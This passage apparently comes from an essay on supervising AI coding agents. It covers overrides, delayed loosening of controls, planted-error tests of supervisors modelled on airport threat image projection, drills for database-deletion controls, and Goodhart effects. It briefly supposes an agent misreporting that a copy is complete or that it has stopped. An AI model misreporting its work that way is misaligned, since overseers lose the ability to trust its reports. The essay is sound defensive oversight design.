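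The alert also delayed treatment for four patients who needed it, two waiting for warfarin and two for the antibiotic. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. None of the four came to harm, but the university's ethics board ended the trial after about six months. The board had at first rejected the study because the alert seemed so certain to work that withholding it from the comparison group would be unethical.

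The alert caused four delays and stopped about 85 more orders out of 194 than the usual arrangement would have. Some of those stops may also have been mistakes, because the trial's measure of success could not separate good stops from bad ones. If a doctor gave up on a necessary antibiotic for three days, that would have counted as a success because the doctor did not reorder it within ten minutes. About 300 patients a year at these hospitals receive both drugs, sometimes for good reason, as with some HIV patients. Doctors can identify the patients who have good reason to take both, which a rule based only on the pair of drugs cannot do.

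### When the later judgement should win

Any way to switch the controls off lets a tired supervisor at half past four overrule the decision they made at nine. Bryan and colleagues examine this conflict through the example of a runner, Rachel, who promises to pay a friend $1,000 if she walks during a ten-mile training session. Before setting off, she thinks running is worth the effort, but on the road she no longer does. The promise is good for her only if $1,000 is enough to keep her running and she was right at the start that running was worth the effort.

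Running Rachel may be the better judge, because she can feel how hard the run is, whereas resting Rachel has partly forgotten. Rachel's choices alone cannot show which of the two is better informed. Economists often treat the earlier, long-run preferences as correct, but Bryan and colleagues call this "just an assumption" and hard to test. They favour looking at psychological evidence as well as choices.

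That evidence helps with a tired supervisor. She wants the same thing all day, so her earlier and later decisions conflict only over facts and judgement. She can think more clearly at nine, but she knows more about what has happened by half past four. This suggests that her later judgement should override her earlier one when she has new information.

The rule works well in some cases. Suppose the security team tells the developer at four o'clock that a protected table is exposing customers' passwords on a public web page. Nobody knew this at nine. If she had known, she would have let the agent delete the table. Waiting until morning would leave the passwords exposed.

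Now suppose the agent proposes deleting a protected table because, it reports, the copy is complete. The agent has been right ninety times today, and the developer's manager wants the migration finished tonight. The developer knew none of this at nine, but she could have predicted it, and she wrote the rule for afternoons when the agent would seem reliable and she would be in a hurry. If facts like these justified an exception, the rule would fail whenever she needed it. The report that the copy is complete also comes from the agent she is supposed to be checking.

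The opposite problem arises if nothing has changed since nine but the developer notices that she protected the wrong table. She meant to list the live customer table but typed the name of a test copy, so the software is now holding up harmless work. She has learned nothing new about the world, so a strict reading of the rule would make her wait all night because of a typo. But if noticing a mistake counts as new information, a tired supervisor who wants to finish will easily find mistakes.

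The developer can decide both cases correctly by asking instead whether she would have written the rule differently if she had been rested and had known everything she knows now. She would have written the same rule for the agent that has been right all day, but she would have fixed the typing error. This question is hard to answer when she is tired, because she has to imagine judging well while she is judging badly. She can still report the fact that she thinks justifies an exception. Software can then confirm that the table holds only test data, or a rested colleague can ask the security team about the passwords.

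How much evidence an exception needs depends on the cost of waiting and on what set off the control. If a harmful deletion would lose L and holding a harmless one costs K, the exception is worth making when the chance of harm is below

K/(K + L).

With L at $50,000 and K at $500, that limit is about 1%. Suppose again that one deletion in a thousand is harmful. If the rule holds every deletion, being held is no evidence that a particular deletion is dangerous, so its chance of harm is still 0.1%. That is below the limit, so on average the exception is worth making.

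A block by a selective control is much stronger evidence of danger. If a classifier catches 89% of harmful deletions and wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless ones, about 18% of the deletions it blocks are harmful. The developer should then leave the block in place unless somebody can check the deletion properly. If waiting would cost $20,000, the chance of harm needed to justify the block rises to about 29%, so on average it would be better to let a blocked deletion go ahead. A control that nobody can override can therefore do harm in an emergency, as it could have done in Philadelphia.

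### Delays and second opinions

One way to build an exit is to let the supervisor tighten a control at once but loosen it only after a delay. If she tightens a control needlessly, she loses some time while the agent waits in a safe state, but if she loosens one needlessly, she may lose the table. The delay should run overnight rather than for ten minutes, so that she has rested before it ends. She should also have to confirm the change in the morning, because otherwise a click she made when tired would take effect without further thought.

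A delay also makes loosening the controls less tempting, because a change that takes effect tomorrow won't get a tired supervisor home any earlier tonight. None of the trials above tested this design, so the case for it rests on reasoning. In Claude Code, by contrast, a user can switch permission modes during a session with a keyboard shortcut. Administrators can set a default mode for the whole organisation, but a default by itself only determines which mode a session starts in.

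Exposed passwords can't wait until morning, so an urgent exception needs a second person who can refuse it. In the Philadelphia trial, pharmacists were already intervening in the comparison group, yet clinicians dropped the order after only 13.5% of alerts. Some of those orders were probably justified, but the result suggests advice alone changes little. After the trial, the hospitals went back to having a pharmacist call to discuss whether to change the prescription. They evidently preferred advice that doctors could ignore to a block that might delay treatment. A company protecting a database can usually be stricter, because waiting seldom harms anyone.

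A colleague who only reads the same prompt adds little protection. If the tired developer catches 5% of dangerous commands and a fresh colleague catches 17%, together they catch about 21%, assuming they miss commands independently. The colleague should instead check the reason for the exception at its source, for instance by calling the security team. The company needs to choose at least two such people in advance so that the developer can reach one of them, preferably from outside the project so that they don't share her deadline.

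The Philippine savings account of Ashraf and colleagues shows how to define exceptions beforehand. Clients could withdraw early if they brought a hospital bill for a medical emergency, a death certificate for a death in the family, or a local official's document confirming that they were moving away. After six months, nobody had used these exceptions, perhaps because nobody needed them or because people in real difficulty found the paperwork too much trouble. The developer could similarly list, at nine, the facts that would justify deleting a protected table and the proof each one requires.

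### Exceptions that expire

An exception made for an emergency should end when the emergency does. If the developer lets the agent delete one table because of the exposed passwords, the permission should cover only that table and expire within the hour. An allow rule in a settings file stays in force until somebody removes it. A developer who adds one a week will have about fifty by the end of the year and will have forgotten why she needed most of them.

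Anthropic's auto mode suspends broad allow rules but leaves them in the user's settings file, so they apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. An expiry date would remove them for good. If the developer still needs a rule after it expires, she can request it again, which gives her or a colleague another chance to ask whether it makes sense.

### Written reasons

Many systems ask people to give a reason when they override a warning, but the reasons are often worthless. At one pharmacy service, pharmacists responded to 93,010 drug alerts by choosing among four reasons. They chose "Clinician Reviewed", which records only that someone had seen the alert, 89.4% of the time, and "Benefit Outweighs Risk", which at least reflects a judgement, 0.5% of the time.

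The developer should have to enter something that another person can check, such as the name and time of the backup that makes a deletion safe. Software could then test the backup before allowing the deletion. Typing the name takes more effort than choosing from a menu and may lead her to discover that the backup does not exist.

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) propose a similar record for consequential decisions about advanced AI, including the standing instructions that agents carry out. Before acting, the organisation would have to record which named person owns the decision, who has challenged it and whether anyone has overridden a warning. They warn that a record written afterwards can show that people heard an objection, but too late for it to change anything. They also argue that naming an owner is only decorative if the record can't change anything.

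In a small team, the most useful result of reviewing overrides may be a better rule. If supervisors keep overriding the same control for good reasons, somebody should rewrite it. If the reasons are bad, the team should make the control harder to override. The review should judge what the supervisor knew when she decided, not how things turned out, as Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend. Otherwise a sensible exception that ended badly will teach other supervisors to refuse exceptions even when they are needed. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to a surgeon who keeps a low death rate by turning away the sickest patients.

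### Money penalties

A company could make supervisors pay for switching off a control. This would do little to stop someone too tired to think about the money, as with the developer's $5,000 promise to a colleague. John's trial also suggests that people who choose their own penalties tend to set them too low. If the company chose a large penalty instead, it could give supervisors a reason to hide overrides, and the company would lose the record it needs to improve its rules.

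The law limits such penalties too. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) compares several countries' rules on penalty clauses in contracts about human oversight of AI. It covers promises companies make to their clients, so it is only a rough guide to agreements with employees.

Since the Supreme Court's 2015 decision in *Cavendish*, a contract clause in England is an unenforceable penalty if what it imposes is out of all proportion to the other side's legitimate interest in having the contract performed. That interest need not be financial, so a company could argue that it has such an interest in keeping a safety control switched on even if nobody suffers a loss. However, Bauer knows of no court that has accepted a similar argument about keeping people capable of taking over from AI.

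American law is stricter about this. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of it, does not recognise such an interest and ties the enforceable amount to the loss. A supervisor who switches off a control for an afternoon usually causes no loss, so a $5,000 penalty would be hard to defend. Austrian courts can reduce excessive penalties. German courts generally can too, unless a merchant promised the penalty in the course of business. An employed developer is not a merchant, so that exception would not apply.

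## Testing the supervisor and the controls

After setting up its controls, a company still has to test whether they work and whether the supervisor is still checking. Asking her won't show whether she is, because it is hard for her to notice her own checking becoming less careful, and few organisations test for this in other ways. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of AI tools for investigators, calls human oversight the "most proposed and least evaluated" part of responsible design. Even the best checkpoint design it covers came without a test of whether analysts catch the agent's errors at the checkpoints.

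Mitchell and colleagues' 2026 inventory of ways to support supervisors includes several measures of how well oversight is working. Some use logs that the agent's software can keep anyway, so they take little extra effort, but every sign of drift in a log can have an innocent cause.

### Signs in the logs

Suppose the developer spent an average of 20 seconds on each approval prompt in March and six seconds in June, and approved 97% of them in both months. Mitchell and colleagues treat falling review time with a steady approval rate as a sign of waning attention, but she may also have learned the job and know what should come next. A better display can also speed people up. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and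 felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate.

Switching to another agent can change the logs too. According to *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), pull requests from GitHub's Copilot received an average of 3.6 human reviews each, while those from Devin and Codex typically received one or two quick ones. A team that moved from Copilot to Codex might log fewer reviews per pull request even if its reviewers were as careful as before.

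When a developer starts reviewing faster, the hardest cause to rule out is that the agent has improved. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes experiments in which people who rarely saw a target were quicker to report that there was none, and missed a larger share of the targets that did appear. A better agent can therefore give the developer a good reason to review faster and also make her worse at catching the remaining errors.

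A review time that does not rise with difficulty is more revealing. A 200-line script takes longer to read than a one-line command, however good the agent is. If she spends four seconds on each, she is not reading the scripts, unless she has already read them elsewhere. The software needs a better measure of difficulty than length, though. The three-word command in the scalex.dev game, for instance, could be judged only by reading the script behind it.

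Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking whether the supervisor disagrees with the agent less over time. A decline could mean that the supervisor has become less careful or that the agent has improved. An independent audit could in principle separate the two causes, because if refusals fell while the share of harmful actions stayed the same, the supervisor must have changed. But harmful actions are rare, so the audit would have to be large. An auditor would have to check about 2,300 actions from each period to reliably distinguish a 2% rate of harmful actions from a 1% rate.

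Comparing the supervisor's morning and afternoon reviews from the same day takes less effort, because the agent is unlikely to have improved in between. The work may have changed, however. A migration often begins with unusual steps and ends with repetitive ones, so the software should compare reviews of the same kind of action, such as deletions.

Another sign, proposed by Mitchell and colleagues, is that the supervisor no longer asks for more information when the stakes rise. But she may have stopped because the agent now shows her what she used to ask for, such as the time of the last backup. Asking doesn't prove that she is checking well, either. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, some people who missed the silent faults had run only generic checks that could not reveal them, and others saw evidence of the fault but misread it. Dissanayake and colleagues had earlier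 interviewed 12 regular AI users and found no single behaviour that consistently marked good or bad oversight. A short instruction could be careless or efficient, and a long exchange could consist of little more than telling the AI to fix whatever had failed.

These signs are enough to justify a closer look. If the time the developer spends reviewing deletions halves during a session, the software can test her directly.

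### What airports learned from planted errors

A planted error is a known fault that a tester puts into the work to see whether the supervisor catches it. It removes the main ambiguity in the logs, because an improvement in the agent can't explain why she allowed a command that the tester knows is harmful.

Airports have used the method for more than twenty years. In threat image projection, an X-ray machine adds an image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scan of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the machine immediately shows whether it had added one. If it had, the screener checks the bag again without the added image; otherwise, someone searches the bag. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million of these added images, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years.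 The machines were set to add one to 2.9% of bags.

The airport also ran covert tests, sending people through security with real prohibited items, and screeners found 79% of the items. Screeners who scored one standard deviation above average on planted images had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%. But screeners found more of the planted images than of the real items, so a score of 90% on planted images does not mean that a screener finds 90% of real weapons. One reason may be that some planted images look artificial. Screeners at one airport judged about a third of them unrealistic.

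Software can test an agent's supervisor by showing her a dangerous command that the agent never proposed, as Anthropic did in an experiment. The software must block the command whatever she clicks. It must also tell her straight away that it was a test, or a supervisor who catches the command might halt the agent's work and call the security team.

The software also has to count how often she refuses harmless commands, since someone who refused everything would catch every planted error. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, found that cabin-baggage screeners' alarm rates when there was no planted image ranged from almost zero to 19% of bags. For checked luggage, the machines could also show whole images of harmless bags, which made it possible to measure false alarms properly.

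### Why people miss rare dangers

Airports plant fake threats partly because people tend to miss what they seldom see. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for targets missed 7% of them when targets appeared in 50% of images and 30% when they appeared in 1%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect and have since found it in radiologists and professional baggage screeners.

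The low-prevalence effect is also hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies, including making people respond more slowly and having them search in pairs. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that the only one that worked was inserting bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback. The bursts also increased false alarms.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one (by 1.8 standard deviations), but they were no worse on average at telling targets from other things. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to find larger effects and the researchers could get usable data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons. If the same thing happens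 at approval prompts, a supervisor will miss rare dangers even after a break.

Planted errors may help with this because they give the supervisor more errors to find. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for a letter T among Ls. A T appeared in 10% of 250 displays. Adding 50 displays that all contained a T raised the overall share to 25%, and the students then found more of the Ts in the original 250, while false alarms stayed rare. In another experiment, students looked for a T or an O, and planting only one of the letters did not make them better at finding the other.

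So if the developer's software plants only deletions, she may get better at spotting deletions but not at noticing a command that leaks a password. The planted errors should also include omissions, such as a migration plan without its backup step. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. The test involved no human reviewers, but it suggests that reviewers can easily fail to look for what is missing.

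Caruso and colleagues found that the low-prevalence effect was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right, probably because most of that feedback confirmed that there had been nothing to find. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) tested a better arrangement on a platform where people label medical images. One in five of the ordinary images showed a cancerous blood cell, and people missed fewer of these cells when half of the images with feedback showed one than when only a fifth did. The developer's software should give her feedback on planted errors, but not each time she allows something harmless.

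Planting errors is not always the best use of reviewers' time. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding test images to breast screening did not improve detection compared with having two people read each scan.

Researchers have started to test people who review AI output by planting errors in it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts agreed with the wrong ratings noticeably less than with the correct ones, yet they revised their own ratings in only 21% of cases where the AI was wrong, compared with 17% where it was right. A supervisor can likewise doubt a command and still allow it, so a test should count only refusals as catches.

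### How many planted errors it takes

Suppose a company wants to know whether its supervisors' catch rate really falls from 17% early in a session to 5% late in it, as in Anthropic's experiment. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size and accepts a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists. The number of planted errors it needs at each of the two points is roughly

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

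where p₁ and p₂ are the two catch rates. This gives 103, and a slightly more exact formula gives about 105.

No one could review that many in a day. If the software planted errors in 3% of prompts, about the same rate as at the airport, the developer would see fewer than three among her ninety. With one planted error early and one late each day, the test would take her 105 working days, or about five months. Twenty supervisors could finish it in just over a week, although they would need somewhat more planted errors because results from the same person tend to be similar. Their pooled results would help the company decide how long a shift should be, but would not show whether this developer had stopped reading on a given afternoon.

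Judging individuals takes even more data. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 planted images per screener were enough for a rough comparison. When the result has consequences for the screener, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend a stricter standard of reliability, which required an average of 214 images. The strictest standard they considered required 481. More images were needed when screeners found a higher share of them, because it is hard to rank people who nearly all score above 90%.

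A preset control has to work at full strength from the first day, because evidence that the supervisor is drifting would take five months to gather. The company can use the results only to adjust the control later.

### After a missed planted error

Mitchell and colleagues call a missed planted error "direct evidence of degraded judgement" and suggest that it could trigger a break, a change of reviewer or retraining. The strength of this evidence depends on how often a fresh supervisor would miss the same error. At Anthropic's rates, a fresh supervisor misses 83% of dangerous commands and a tired one misses 95%. If the supervisor was equally likely to be fresh or tired beforehand, a miss raises the chance that she is tired from 50% to only 53%.

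A planted error works better as a trigger if rested supervisors nearly always catch it. If they catch 90% and tired supervisors catch 40%, a miss raises the chance that the supervisor is tired to 86%, and a company could detect the decline with about 13 planted errors at each point instead of 105. But planting more obviously dangerous commands may not be enough, because the commands in Anthropic's experiment were already clearly dangerous. Supervisors probably also need to know that tests are coming, as airport screeners do. Easy errors are a poor guide to how many subtle ones a supervisor would catch, so a company also needs to plant harder ones.

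Even when planted errors are easy to spot, a fresh supervisor who faces four a day will miss at least one on about a third of days, so the response to a miss should be one she can tolerate that often. The software could immediately return to the morning's strictest limits and hold every deletion until the next day, which protects the data whatever caused the miss. It could then require a break, and someone else should recheck the risky commands she has allowed since she last caught a planted error.

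If she misses another one after the break, tiredness is probably not the main cause, and a different reviewer should take over. If a rested colleague misses the same error, the prompt may be the problem. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, notes that people monitor badly when the system hides relevant cues, delays them or scatters them across several places.

A company that adds reviewers should let any one of them block a command. Epping and colleagues describe an experiment in which students missed 51.1% of cancerous cells when only one image in ten showed a cancerous cell. Taking the majority verdict of seven students raised the miss rate, because most of them tended to make the same mistake. If three tired supervisors each independently caught 5% of dangerous commands, a majority vote would block 0.7% of those commands, while letting any one supervisor refuse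 would block 14%.

### Drills for the controls

The controls need tests of their own. If a control has stopped nothing for three months, the agent may have behaved well or the control may have broken, and the logs will look the same either way. A drill that deliberately triggers the control can show whether it still works.

Drills should take place in a copy of the real environment where, unlike at PocketOS, the agent can't find a key to live data. A schedule of drills for the developer's migration might look like this.

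| Drill | What should happen |
|---|---|
| The agent runs a script that deletes a protected table | The database refuses, and the table stays intact |
| The software that checks deletions crashes | The database refuses all deletions until the software works again |
| A trigger fires halfway through a batch | The batch finishes or cancels as a whole, scheduled jobs disappear, the agent's credentials stop working, and the software records the last completed batch |
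| The supervisor asks to loosen a rule at half past four | The rule stays in force until she confirms the change the next morning |
| Someone requests an urgent exception at night | A second person answers and checks the reason at its source |

A drill that stops the agent partway through a batch tests whether it reaches its safe state, which testing the stop button alone would not show. Someone should check the database afterwards, because the agent may report that it has stopped when a copying job scheduled for midnight could still run.

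A control can pass many drills in a row and still fail often. If it fails with probability p each time, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent drills is (1 − p)ⁿ. This drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 20 drills without a failure, the control could still fail about 15% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that it fails less than 1% of the time, the company would need about 300 drills without a failure.

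Software can run 300 drills overnight, but the drills have to differ. A fixed rule that blocks one command will block it every time, so repeating that command 300 times shows little more than trying it once. The drills should include attempts to delete the table through a script, through the hosting provider's programming interface and through any other route the team can think of. The rule of three applies only to the kinds of attempt the drills represent, and the next accident may happen by a route the team didn't test.

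Drills should also include harmless actions, to measure false stops. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) describes such a test. The researchers put 65 defects and 69 harmless changes into copies of their software, then passed them through a set of fixed checks and a review by an AI model. Together, these stopped 64 of the 65 defects. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 7%. The researchers also recorded why the reviewer rejected each defect, and in two of 46 cases the reason was something other than the planted defect.

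They then compared different AI models as reviewers. The models caught between 31 and 46 of the 47 defects that reached them, and rejected between 0 and 40 of the 69 harmless changes. The researchers chose the model that caught the most defects, although it also rejected the most harmless changes. That may suit research code, but few supervisors would put up with so many false stops. Even a model that rejected none of the 69 harmless changes could still have a false-stop rate of about 4%, or between three and four false stops in a day of ninety harmless actions. Showing that the rate is below the 0.4% that Anthropic reported for auto mode would take about 750 harmless actions with no false stops.

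The team can collect those numbers with less effort from ordinary work by keeping a weekly count of stops, false stops and overrides. A sudden rise in false stops often means that the work has changed and the rule no longer fits it. If overrides rise while false stops stay the same, people may have found an easy way round the control. If both fall to zero, somebody should check that the control is still on.

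### Surveillance

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that timing every click and planting errors to catch people out is a form of workplace surveillance. They warn that an employer could reuse the data to judge people's performance, and they leave open how to weigh that risk against the benefits. The worry is realistic. The European Union requires extra training for airport screeners who score too low on planted images, and some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores.

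With only a few planted errors a week, the company cannot fairly tell a careless supervisor from an unlucky one, so it loses little by promising not to judge individuals by the results. It can pool the results across the team instead. When a supervisor misses an error, the software can immediately tighten the limits or call a break without reporting the miss to her manager. The company should also tell supervisors beforehand that it plants errors and what happens when they miss one.

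Supervisors may still doubt the promise, because a company that holds the records can change its mind. Deleting individual results after a few days would make the promise easier to believe, but also make it harder to notice when one person needs help.

Passi and Singh warn that people who oversee agents can become "moral crumple zones", who take the blame for failures that others caused. They argue that organisations should assign oversight only to people who have the time, training and authority to intervene. If a supervisor misses a planted error at the end of a day of ninety prompts, the workload may be partly to blame, and the company should be prepared to reduce the number of prompts. A developer who works alone can avoid most of these problems by having the software test her at random and show the results only to her.

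### Working to the measure

Once people know what the company measures, they can improve the number without improving the work. Mitchell and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target. Measures taken from logs are especially easy to manipulate, because a supervisor can leave each prompt open for twenty seconds while she reads her email, refuse a harmless command now and then, and request evidence that she never opens. A company should therefore not set targets for review time or refusals.

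Tests with planted errors are harder to cheat on because the supervisor usually has to read the commands to catch the errors. If she reads every prompt because one of them might be a test, she is doing what the company wants. She can still cheat by learning what the tests look like. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners found a larger share of the planted images over the four years, but the researchers could not tell from the data whether the screeners had become more skilled or had learned to recognise the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images each year. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing more of the easy images when the average score approaches 90%, and removing images with visible flaws.

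They also advise against relying on planted images alone. A screener who learns that the machine did not add a threat may wrongly assume that the bag is safe, and covert tests with real objects help correct that habit. A company can similarly ask a colleague to slip an occasional harmful-looking request into the developer's work by a route the testing software does not use, such as a change to the agent's instructions or a file the agent will read. The colleague should direct the request at an empty table, so that nothing is lost if both the developer and the controls miss it.
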